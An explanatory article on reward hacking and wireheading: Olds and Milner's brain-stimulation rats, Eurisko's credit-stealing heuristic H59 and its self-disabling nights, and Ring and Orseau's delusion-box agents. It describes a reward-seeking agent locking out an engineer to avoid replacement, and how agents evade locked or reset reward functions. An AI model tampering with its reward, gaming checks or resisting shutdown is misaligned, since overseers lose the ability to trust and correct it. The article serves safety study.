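# Reward hacking by self-stimulation: how a reward-seeking agent can fake achievement, and how designers try to prevent it

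## What reward is and how an agent can fake it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a number that scores its behaviour. Designers try to make the number rise when the program does what they want. Reward hacking is getting a high number by any route without doing what they want. Wireheading is reward hacking by self-stimulation, in which the program acts on the machinery that produces its own score, much as a rat does when it presses a lever wired to its brain. Programmers saw something similar in the early 1980s in Eurisko, a discovery program in which one rule of thumb raised its own score by being credited with what other rules had accomplished. Researchers still find reward hacking in the language models of 2026.

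### The learning loop

An agent is a program, robot or animal that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes the usual model, in which the two take turns. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward signal, which is a single number. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which can be as simple as "if there is dirt ahead, vacuum" or as complex as a large neural network.

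A reward function is the rule or program that turns information about the situation into the reward signal, which is a number. In chess, it might be a line of code that gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else; the 1 or 0 that reaches the agent is the reward signal. The reward function is the designers' attempt to measure how well the agent does the task they intend. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage that task, from the observed reward, which is the only one the agent receives and learns from.

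Agents usually have to weigh reward now against reward later. What they maximise is the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which each one counts for less the further off it is. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a delivery robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 needs three steps to deliver a parcel, and gets a reward of 10 on the third step and nothing before or after. Its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Now suppose the depot has a forgotten test button that puts a 1 into the reward signal at every step while the robot holds it down, and that the robot must commit to either the parcel or the button. Holding the button forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the robot chooses the button, because the return is calculated the same way whether a reward is real or fake. With γ = 0.8, the parcel's return is 6.4 and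 the button's is only 5, so the robot delivers the parcel.

### Rats, wires and the word "wireheading"

James Olds, a psychologist with little experience of brain surgery, and Peter Milner, a graduate student, made the discovery behind the word at McGill University in 1953. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) calls it "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight". Olds aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain but missed, and the tip ended up in the forebrain. When he switched on the current while the rat was in a particular corner, the rat tended to return to it.

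Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account of what followed. The experimenters could steer the animal to almost any spot in its box with small shocks. After 24 hours without food, it ran down one arm of a T-shaped maze, stopped halfway, where it received the current, and never went on to the food at the end. Milner then built a box in which a lever switched on the current. The first rat in the box pressed the lever about once every five seconds. After half an hour the experimenter turned the current off, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

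Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, systematically tested whether rats would press a lever to stimulate their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for thirty minutes, and each rat's score was the share of 30-second intervals with at least one press. The figures for the 15 rats, given in SimpleStudy's revision notes *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, show that the effect depended heavily on where the electrodes were. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, responded in 75 to 92% of the intervals with the current on and 6 to 21% with it off. Two rats with electrodes in another part of the brain, the medial geniculate, responded in 0% of the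 intervals with the current on and 21 to 31% with it off.

A score of that sort is the same for one press as for fifty. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed. With no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. With rewarding current, the rate was 200 an hour or more, and at the best sites it reached 7,000. One animal kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they tolerated far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone a day without eating would tolerate for food.

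Olds used a maze to test whether rats in a small box press out of some mechanical compulsion. Over four days, the average time for the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds to 12. The rats had not yet had any current that day, so they seemed to be running in order to get it.

The novelist Larry Niven coined "wireheading" in the 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. Niven's wireheads are people with an implant in the brain's pleasure centre, and they usually die of self-neglect. Artificial intelligence researchers later applied the word to programs and kept much of the fiction. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats in the 1954 experiments forgot to eat and sleep, but Olds's results varied with the electrode site. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed a lever for current until they were exhausted. A rat with a septal electrode, the placement that gave the famous 1954 results,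 pressed about 1,000 times an hour in one-hour sessions but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours, apparently because it was satiated. Later experimenters did get rats to starve themselves by offering food and current together for a limited time each day, so the self-neglect is real but depends on the electrode site and the experimental set-up.

The neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge came to doubt the 1950s view, recalled by Norgren, that reinforcement meant reward and reward meant pleasure. They explain why in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Rats lick their lips at tastes they like and shake their heads at tastes they dislike. When current through one of the "pleasure" electrodes drove rats to eat more sweets, they reacted as if they disliked the taste. In the psychiatrist Robert Heath's experiments, patient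 B-19 pressed a button some 1,500 times in three hours to receive brain stimulation. Kringelbach and Berridge found no record of the patient saying it felt nice, and they think the current produced craving. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) traces "wanting" to a large, distributed brain system and "liking" to a smaller set of hotspots within it.

The craving view is now well supported, but it does not fully settle what the current felt like. The rats' facial expressions showed their reaction to the food, not to the current, and Heath reported that B-19 had feelings of pleasure and warmth. Reinforcement learning does not depend on the answer, because a reward signal is a number that training or planning is meant to increase, whether or not anything feels good. The rat experiments are relevant because they show that an animal will work for the signal even after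 an experimenter has disconnected that signal from food, safety and everything else it normally tracks.

### Three ways for a cleaning robot to fake its work

A robot vacuum cleaner might have a camera and a reward function that compares each image with the one before and gives a point for every patch of dirt that has disappeared. The intended task is to clean the floor.

The robot could repeatedly tip out its dustbin and vacuum up the same dirt. This is reward farming, which means repeating an event in the world for its reward without tampering with the reward channel. The camera and scoring program still work, and the robot earns every point by removing real dirt. In reward-function tampering, the robot could get into its own software and edit the score, or rewrite the scoring program to give a million points per image. In reward-input tampering, the scoring program is unchanged but runs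 on false information. For example, the robot could lower a flap over the lens so that all the dirt vanishes from the image, collect the points, then lift the flap and do it again.

A better reward function fixes some of these problems. Suppose the designers instead take off a point for every patch of dirt in view. Spilling the bin now loses the robot points, so it stops spilling dirt to farm reward. It can still avoid the penalty by covering its lens, which it need only do once, and it can edit the score as easily as before.

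Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used a cleaning robot in much the same way in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In their account of wireheading, they note that reinforcement learning theory treats reward as simply arriving from the environment, while in a real system a sensor or a set of transistors has to compute it, even when it is as abstract as the score in a board game. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with that hardware. They conclude that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace the objective function. They worry most about systems in which a human gives the reward, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person.

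The remedies they list are partial, as they admit. Capping the reward rules out extremely large rewards, but a robot can still collect a modest one by shutting its eyes. Designers can train the reward function beforehand and freeze it so that the agent cannot influence it, but then they cannot improve it either. They can use computer security methods to isolate the agent from its reward signal, though these will not catch every bug. They can also plant trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that set off an alarm when the agent exploits them, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise and avoid them.

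Authors do not agree on how much of all this to call wireheading.

| What the robot does | Amodei and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues | Majha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spills dirt and cleans it up again | Reward hacking, but not wireheading | Gaming, which is outside reward tampering | Specification gaming |
| Edits its score or scoring program | Wireheading | Reward-function tampering, also known as wireheading | Wireheading |
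| Covers its camera | Reward hacking, because the robot sees its goal only in part | Reward-input tampering | Wireheading |

The main disagreement is over whether closing a flap over the camera counts as wireheading. Closing the flap is an ordinary movement that replaces no hardware, which is a reason to group it with other reward hacking. But it doesn't clean the floor, and it earns reward only by affecting the reward channel. That is a good reason to group it with the electrode and to count both kinds of tampering as wireheading. The rat belongs with reward-function tampering, where Everitt and colleagues place it, because the current bypasses the senses. It is an imperfect model for artificial agents, though, because experimenters installed the rat's wire, while the worry about artificial agents is that they will find or build their own.

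### Achievements that happen inside the agent

If a robot is rewarded for delivering a parcel, anyone can check the doorstep without relying on the robot's report. But when the achievement is understanding something, learning something or having a good idea, often only the system that gets the reward can observe it.

Designers can have good reasons to use intrinsic reward, which the reward function computes from the agent's own internal state. For example, it can make an agent explore when the outside world offers no reward for a long time. One common choice is to reward learning progress, or how much the agent's predictions have improved. But the agent's actions help determine what it predicts, remembers and compares, so it can influence its own reward. Amodei and colleagues add that a reward function for an abstract goal may have to rely on a learned model, such as a neural network, to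 judge whether the agent has met the goal, and certain inputs can fool such a model.

Majha and colleagues work through a case where the reward depends on belief. Suppose the cleaning robot earns reward for believing that the room is clean, instead of for seeing no dirt. Closing its eyes no longer earns it reward, because a black image is no evidence that the dirt is gone. But the belief is data in the robot's memory. A robot that can edit its memory could insert the belief that the room is clean, or change the routine that updates its beliefs so that every observation counts as evidence of cleanliness.

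Rewriting the robot's beliefs is worse than covering its camera in one respect, because it erases the record that the floor was dirty. A robot with its camera covered may still hold an accurate record, which an engineer could find. If someone asks a robot with rewritten beliefs about the floor, it will say the floor is clean and believe it, so its honesty won't reveal the problem.

An examiner can partly check a mental achievement, such as understanding, from outside by setting new problems or asking for predictions about data the agent has never seen. Teachers do this because students who have reread a chapter often feel that they know it when they don't. But exams take effort and come late, while many learning systems need a reward at every step, and the easiest way to get a judgement that often is from the agent itself.

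### Planning for reward and being shaped by it

Saying that an agent "goes for" reward hides an important difference between agents. Some agents plan. They use a model of their environment to predict the return from possible sequences of actions, then choose the sequence with the highest. A planning robot could cover its lens without ever having done so before, because its model predicts that this will earn points. Majha and colleagues observed similar behavior in simulated planners on square grids, where dispensers gave ordinary reward and one blue tile replaced the reward signal with a number of about 10¹⁶. Planners with little computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but those that looked far enough ahead used it consistently.

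In other agents, past reward has only shaped the policy. During training, an algorithm strengthens whichever actions came before reward, and the resulting policy may not represent reward at all. Such a robot will cover its lens if doing so happened to be followed by points during training, or if it learned some similar habit. It may also keep cleaning floors long after the engineers have disconnected the reward. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent comes to want reward.

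Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an agent is anticipating reward or acting from habit. A rat that runs straight to the lever may be anticipating the current, or it may just have a well-drilled habit. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would raise its observed reward. Their definition makes no detailed assumption about the kind of reasoning the agent would need to act on that goal. The difference does matter for remedies, however. Amodei and colleagues suggest one that works only on agents that make plans, in which the original reward function, while still in place, gives the agent negative reward for planning to replace it.

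## Eurisko: a program that credited itself with others' discoveries

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on Eurisko, a program meant to make discoveries in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games. Eurisko could edit nearly everything in its memory, including the rules that guided its work and the records of how well those rules had performed.

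### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program called AM, the Automated Mathematician. Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. AM used these to reach arithmetic and prime numbers, but after about 200 discoveries it began producing concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics for sets were a poor guide to arithmetic, and that a discovery program had to be able to discover new heuristics too.

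*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the design that followed. Eurisko stored each concept as a "unit", a record with labelled slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had one slot for the kind of thing it was and another for the person or heuristic that had created the unit. It also had two scores on a scale from 0 to 1000. One measured how useful energy guns were on ships. It fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that armour could make a ship immune to them. The other measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko. It fell from 500 to 400 after comparisons between the gun and other weapons took up time and yielded little information.

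Heuristics were units too, so they had scores and other heuristics could edit them. One heuristic was to try generalising any operator that had often succeeded. When Eurisko applied this to a successful heuristic called H12, it made a variant by changing an AND to an OR in the test for when H12 might be relevant. The variant passed the test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than H12, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

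A heuristic could rewrite itself. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic that used a lot of computing time and produced a version of itself that ran only when there was time to spare. The new version gained worth while the original lost it, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

Eurisko repeatedly chose a topic, then a task, then some heuristics to try on the task, and recorded what happened. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics with higher worth. A heuristic's worth rated its past work, but it also affected how often the heuristic would run in future. In that respect, worth acted much like a reward signal.

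### The rule that signed other rules' work

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it excitedly but could not see at first what it was doing so well. By monitoring it, they found that when Eurisko rated another heuristic's conjecture highly, H59 would add its own name to the discoverers. Eurisko judged heuristics partly by how often they contributed to good results, so H59 got credit for work it had not done.

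The table below shows how this could happen, using four invented rules and invented numbers. Every rule starts the night with a worth of 500 and gains 50 points for each highly rated conjecture that lists it as a discoverer. The program makes nine such conjectures during the night.

| Invented rule | What it does | Conjectures it helped to make | Conjectures that list it | Worth in the morning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
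| A | Studies extreme cases | 4 | 4 | 700 |
| B | Tries giving an operation the same input twice | 3 | 3 | 650 |
| C | Loosens conditions that few things meet | 2 | 2 | 600 |
| D | Adds its name to highly rated conjectures | 0 | 9 | 950 |

Rule D scores highest because it is on every list. Rules A, B and C lose no points, so their scores look normal. But D will run before them whenever worth decides the order. D would also be a natural target for the heuristic that generalises successful operators, which could fill the system with variants of it.

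Lenat had Eurisko record where each unit came from partly so that heuristics could look for patterns, such as what happened whenever a certain heuristic tried to create examples. Putting D's name on every good conjecture would also make some of those patterns false.

H59 tampered with its reward input by changing the records used to calculate worth, while the formula stayed the same. It did so without any plan to raise its score. Eurisko made new heuristics by modifying old ones and kept those that scored well, and H59 scored very well because it credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

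H59 was also fairly easy to catch, because people noticed its worth of 999. If it had claimed credit for only one in ten good conjectures, people might have thought it was a moderately useful heuristic and left it in the system for much longer.

Later versions of the story differ in detail from Lenat's, in which H59 claims credit for conjectures as Eurisko makes them. In Johnson's version, the heuristic searches the pool of new concepts for those with the highest worth and puts its name in their creator slots. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes a retelling by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who calls the rule a "parasite" and says it claimed credit for highly rated rules. In the version on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, the rule also claims to have created other heuristics, which would cause Eurisko to use it more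 often. Lenat's version is the most reliable, since he was there and published it first, but in all four the rule gets its credit by falsifying a record of authorship.

### The nights when Eurisko did nothing

Yampolskiy quotes Lenat on a different failure. Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it the next morning in a state "best described as 'dead'". During the night, the program had changed its own rules of judgement to rate making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries. Eurisko could then meet the new standard by staying idle, since an idle program makes no errors.

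Suppose a discovery and a night without errors are each worth 100 points. A night of work that produces one discovery and a few errors scores 100. An idle night always scores 100, while a night of work may produce no discovery.

This was reward-function tampering, because Eurisko changed the standard itself. It need not have been looking for an easier goal, although Lenat describes it as deciding to "commit suicide". A program that keeps editing its own standards may eventually happen on one that it can meet by doing nothing. Once it stops working, it also stops editing, so the bad standard stays until somebody intervenes.

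The evidence for this story is weaker than for H59. Yampolskiy attributes the passage to Lenat in 1983, but it isn't in *EURISKO*, which pairs H59 with a different bug. There, Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem. *EURISKO* does make the idle nights believable, though. Lenat had hoped the program would make useful changes to the code that controlled it, but he reports that its attempts always caused bugs.

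### Putting the scoring code out of reach

Lenat found it hard to prevent tricks like H59's because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Protected code stops heuristics from rewriting the formula for worth. But H59 hadn't changed the formula, so to stop it the protected code would also have to control the list of discoverers. For example, that code could record which heuristics had run and block other code from adding entries. The same problem comes up now when a language model is asked to fix a program and can edit the tests that will grade the fix.

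Even an accurate list of the heuristics involved in a discovery can give credit to the wrong one. A heuristic could make a trivial change to every promising concept, such as tidying up its name. It would then have taken part in every discovery, and a protected record would correctly list it. Preventing this would require a better measure of how much each heuristic contributed, which protecting the record does not provide.

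Eurisko's most famous success came in 1981, when Lenat entered a fleet designed largely by the program in a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game with a very long rulebook. Eurisko couldn't alter the rules or the referees' decisions, but it won with the help of what Lenat calls loopholes. Under one rule, for instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next power of ten below it. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

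The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that made it worthwhile for a fleet to sink its own damaged ships so they would not slow it down. Johnson reports that the organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and that he stayed away.

Whether this was reward hacking depends on what the task was. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and Eurisko did that. If he had wanted designs for real warships, a crew of 101 would have been a way to score without doing the task, and protecting the scoring code would not have prevented it.

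Protecting code also limits a program like Eurisko, which is supposed to improve its own judgement, because it can't improve code it isn't allowed to change. Lenat kept the protected part small and did a good deal of the judging himself. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he "understood and liked". That gave Eurisko a second source of reward outside the protected code, one that could favour heuristics for being easy to understand.

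Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued more broadly in section 6.13 of *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind able to trigger the pleasure of success whenever it liked would no longer need to accomplish anything to get it, and so would stop accomplishing things.

Eurisko supports this only in part. H59 accomplished nothing, but the rest of the program kept working, and H59 depended on that work because it needed other heuristics' discoveries to add its name to. The idle nights are closer to what Minsky had in mind, since the whole program stopped. In that case, though, Eurisko had made success easier to achieve rather than faking it.

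Minsky's argument also assumes that the mind works for the pleasure of success. Someone who wants a bridge across a river still has to build one, even if they can make themselves feel successful without it. Some researchers believe that sufficiently rational agents would refuse to wirehead for a similar reason, but Yampolskiy objects that real agents can't predict the effects of changing themselves well enough to get every such decision right.

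### Other ways to protect the reward

Yampolskiy's survey groups Lenat's repair with other proposals to hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function. These make the function harder for an agent to edit, but they don't make its inputs trustworthy. The robot vacuum, for example, could still cover its camera.

Yampolskiy expects this kind of protection to work for early systems and others less capable than humans, but to backfire with superintelligent ones. A superintelligent system might break the security, get someone else to break it, or pressure its designers once it realised they had limited its access. The restriction might also make the system less capable. People can't normally edit their own reward systems either, but they can stimulate them with drugs, which Yampolskiy counts as a form of wireheading.

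Another proposal is to let the agent change its reward function but restore the original after a short time or a set number of steps. This could help a great deal with accidents. If an outside process had restored Eurisko's old standards every hour, a change like the one that made it value having no errors would have wasted at most an hour instead of a night. The reset would have to come from outside because a program that has shut itself off can't restore anything.

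Resetting works much less well against an agent that is trying to get a high score because, as Yampolskiy points out, the agent can make the change again. Suppose a robot earns 1 point a minute by cleaning, but can spend a minute editing its reward function to get 1,000 points a minute whatever it does. If the function resets every ten minutes, the robot can earn 10 points between resets by cleaning or 9,000 by editing first. To make editing a waste of time, the designers would have to reset the function more often than once a minute or cancel the points as well.

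Designers could also build in a "revulsion" that makes an agent avoid trying to change its reward function. The penalty Amodei and colleagues suggest for planning to replace the reward function works similarly. Either measure could stop an agent that recognises it is considering such a change, but not H59, which did not represent adding a name to a list as cheating. Yampolskiy thinks revulsion has much the same weaknesses as an inaccessible reward function, and the two are connected in practice, because an agent that can edit its own code may be able to remove the revulsion.

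Yampolskiy credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a related idea, which is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its goals. Designers adjust the reward so that the agent neither gains nor loses from such a change, so it has no reason to make one. Yampolskiy objects that indirect actions or other agents could get around this. An indifferent agent would also have no reason to stop others from changing its goals, or to repair them after an accident.

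Human societies rely heavily on people policing one another, and Yampolskiy gives the examples of laws against drugs, religious rules, surveillance and rehabilitation programmes. He doubts that laws and regulations would work well on intelligent machines, but thinks networked machines might police each other, because one that isn't receiving the fake reward could notice another that is and correct it. Lenat did something like this for Eurisko when he checked it each morning.

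Unlike a lock, an inspector can catch tricks that the designers never thought of. But inspection takes time, and the inspector must have no stake in the result. Yampolskiy cites an example from the economics writers Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, in which teachers began to help students cheat when schools tied teachers' salaries to test scores. Machines that shared a reward could have the same reason to overlook each other's tampering.

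Yampolskiy considers whether competition might solve the problem without any policing. Machines that wirehead would stagnate, while those that kept working would get more resources and keep improving. He thinks this could apply to machines at or below human level, but probably not to a superintelligent machine with no rivals. Even among rivals, it works only if they compete over something they can't fake. Eurisko's heuristics competed for worth, and H59 was winning by taking credit for others' discoveries.

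## The delusion box: ideal agents that can edit what they perceive

Eurisko found its tricks by chance, by changing its rules and keeping the changes that scored well. An agent that could predict the consequences of its actions would not have to rely on chance. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what such an agent would do if it could edit its observations before receiving them. They assumed unlimited computing power so that the answer would depend on what the agent maximises, not on how well it plans. They considered four agents with different aims and concluded that three would deceive themselves.

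### How AIXI chooses an action

All four agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment except that some computer program could produce it. It considers every possible program and rules out those that don't fit its observations. It gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose a lamp has gone on, off, on and off. One program that fits makes the lamp alternate forever, and another leaves it off from then on. If the second program is ten bits longer, it gets 1/1,024 as much weight as the first.

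To choose an action, AIXI works out how much reward each remaining program would give it for each course of action, and averages the results by weight. No computer can do this exactly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic", meaning that they exist outside their environment and affect it only through a fixed channel.

In slightly simplified notation, Ring and Orseau's formulas are:

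chosen action = the a with the highest v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, k) × u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The history h is everything the agent has done and observed. Actions are written a and observations o, so ha is the history plus one more action, and hao also includes the observation that follows. The value v measures how good the agent expects the future to be. ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o after doing a, and Σₒ sums over all possible observations. The utility u(h) scores the history at each step, and w(t, k) is the weight that an agent choosing at step t gives to utility at step k. maxₐ takes the value of the best next action. Each round of the calculation covers one more future step.

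In AIXI itself, utility is simply the reward signal. Ring and Orseau made their other agents by changing the utility and the weights.

### Three agents that would use the box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent directly change its own inputs. In Ring and Orseau's version, the agent outputs an ordinary action at every step, along with a small program that turns the real observation into the one the agent receives. This program could show the agent a spotless floor or anything else, while the flap over the robot vacuum's camera is a crude delusion box that can only show black.

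| Agent | Utility | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal, from 0 to 1 | A fixed number, all equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | All, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | A fixed number, all equally | Yes |
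| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more possible environments it has ruled out | Only one, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

Ring and Orseau present these verdicts as "statements" backed by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. They support the verdicts on the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents with short calculations, and the other two verdicts with informal reasoning.

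The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to change the reward to 1 and leave the rest alone. The only obstacle is that it may not be sure the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward for working normally in a world with a box. Trying the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Working normally gives at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), because the reward for work in a world without a box could be as high as 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 71% if r̄ is 0.6.

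The goal-seeking agent can need much less certainty because its utility halves with every step of delay. If its goal is to see a finished wall, building one might take ten steps, while the box can produce the right images in three. Real success is then worth 1/1,024 and fake success 1/8, so trying the box is worthwhile if P is above 1/128 (about 0.8%). If the wall took only three steps to build, the box would offer no advantage. This agent treats a picture of a wall as a wall because its utility depends only on observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard responded by making utility depend on the agent's model of the world instead.

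The prediction-seeking agent would program the box to show something easy to predict, such as an endless blank screen. Ring and Orseau argue that it would learn about the box before it learned to predict the real world. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possible environments, by weight. If the true environment starts with a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent may make about 1,000 mistakes before it can predict everything. But many environments contain a delusion box, and if their combined weight is 1/2¹⁰, the agent becomes confident that it is in one of them after only about ten mistakes. After that, looking at the real world can only cause more mistakes.

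### Why knowledge is harder to fake

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its history as improbable as possible by its own earlier estimates, because improbable observations rule out the most environments. Suppose each of three closed drawers may hold a coin, so there are eight equally likely arrangements. If the agent opens all three, only one arrangement remains, and its history has a probability of 1/8. If it instead programs the box to show a coin in every drawer, it knows beforehand what it will see, so its history keeps a probability of 1 and it learns nothing.

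In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau gives this as the reason that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment." He suspected that no other non-trivial utility function had this property. It separates knowledge from successful prediction, since an agent that wanted to predict well could walk into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did, while a knowledge-seeking agent would give the trap no value.

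Ring and Orseau conclude that a version of this agent that already knows which environment it is in won't use the box consistently, though their conclusion allows occasional use. They expect the version that has to learn its environment to behave similarly. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proves that a knowledge-seeking learner explores optimally in the long run for some choices of the weights. But Orseau told MIRI that the agent works only in deterministic environments, where nothing happens by chance.

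Although the agent can't surprise itself with a program it chose, it may stare at a detuned television forever if its environment involves chance. Every frame of static is improbable, so the agent's score improves even though it learns nothing useful. Orseau accepts that one could call this self-delusion, but it is closer to reward farming because the static is real and the agent has not altered its inputs.

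Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter therefore worked on a version for environments that involve chance. Its utility can be defined as information gain, which is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Opening one of the three drawers gives one bit of information, since it halves the possibilities, and a frame of static gives none. Aslanides's master's thesis *AIXIJS* (Australian National University, 2016) compared the two approaches in simulation. Agents that sought improbable observations got stuck at a tile that produced noise, while an agent that sought information gain explored normally. In another test, the information-gain agent explored nearly 99% of a small maze in 200 steps, against 87% and 73% for two agents that sought improbable observations. Designers of practical curiosity rewards have also had to deal with agents getting stuck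 on noise.

Information gain still depends on the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring studied environments that can read and change an agent's memory of its history, and Orseau says that an agent would generally find it hard to notice such changes. If a robot forgot what was in the three drawers, it would gain another three bits by opening them again. An agent that earns reward for every new bit therefore has a reason to make itself forget, unless its designers also subtract the bits it forgets. This incentive doesn't arise if the agent scores what it will know at some later date.

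### Why a deluded agent might resist being switched off

Ring and Orseau considered agents whose code the world could change, and concluded that an agent using the delusion box is not necessarily harmless, even though it has all the reward it can get.

Orseau and Ring had begun with a simpler case. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), agents could modify their own code, and the environment could read that code but not change it. The environment could then offer what they called the Simpleton Gambit, which *Universal agents and utility functions* describes as a Faustian deal that offers an agent maximal utility if it lets itself be turned into a simpleton. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a simpleton can take only some default action, and an agent that maximises utility would accept. If the agent were wrong about the offer, it would get very little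 and could no longer do anything about it. Yampolskiy reports that goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents would modify their code under this kind of pressure, but a "survival agent", whose only aim is to preserve its original code, would not.

In the delusion paper, the environment can also change the agent's code, so an engineer could erase the agent or replace it with a simpleton. Ring and Orseau argue that, under certain conditions, a reward-seeking agent then has the same best policy as a survival agent. While its code is intact, the agent sets its reward to 1. If a simpleton replaces it, the box returns 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code survives, and the survival agent's utility is defined the same way.

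Suppose the agent looks 100 steps ahead and expects an engineer to replace it after 20. It will get a total reward of 20 if it does nothing, or 100 if it can keep the engineer out by locking the door. It loses no reward by locking the door, because the program in the box keeps running while the agent carries out ordinary actions. It also needs to fake only its reward, so it can still see the engineer coming. The agent would therefore have a reason to lock the door even if it had no fear of death.

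The argument relies on the reward stopping when the simpleton takes over. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the original agent would get the same total either way and would have no reason to resist. The Simpleton Gambit is attractive because the reward continues. So reward-seeking does not always lead to self-preservation, and an engineer who could guarantee continued reward might face no resistance from this agent. The argument also concerns an agent that already knows its environment, although Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learner to end up behaving the same way.

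Survival is harder for agents that have to replace everything they see. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. Or it might achieve its goal in the real world instead. The prediction-seeking agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It can avoid prediction errors by watching a blank screen, but then it can't see danger, and if it looks around, it makes errors.

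The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to stay intact, since a simpleton can't explore intelligently. But it still has to find things out, so it keeps exploring, though more timidly than it would if nothing could harm it. A pure survival agent may stop exploring altogether. If one action has sometimes led the environment to delete its code for a step, the agent will eventually stop trying that action and never learn whether the danger has passed.

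### How far ahead the agent looks

Ring and Orseau's box is always within reach, with no penalty for using it. Suppose instead that a robot gets a reward of 0.6 per step for normal work, and that reaching the box takes three steps with no reward. After that, the box gives a reward of 1 per step. Over n steps, work yields 0.6n and the box n − 3, so the box is better when n is more than 7.5. Over seven steps, work yields 4.2 and the box 4, while over eight, work yields 4.8 and the box 5. A robot that always looks exactly seven steps ahead will never go to the box, because it faces the same comparison at every step.

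If the robot discounts future reward by a factor γ per step instead of stopping at a fixed horizon, work is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and the box is worth γ³/(1 − γ). The box is worth more when γ³ is greater than 0.6, so when γ is above about 0.84. For example, work is worth more at γ = 0.8 (3 versus 2.56), and the box is worth more at γ = 0.9 (7.29 versus 6).

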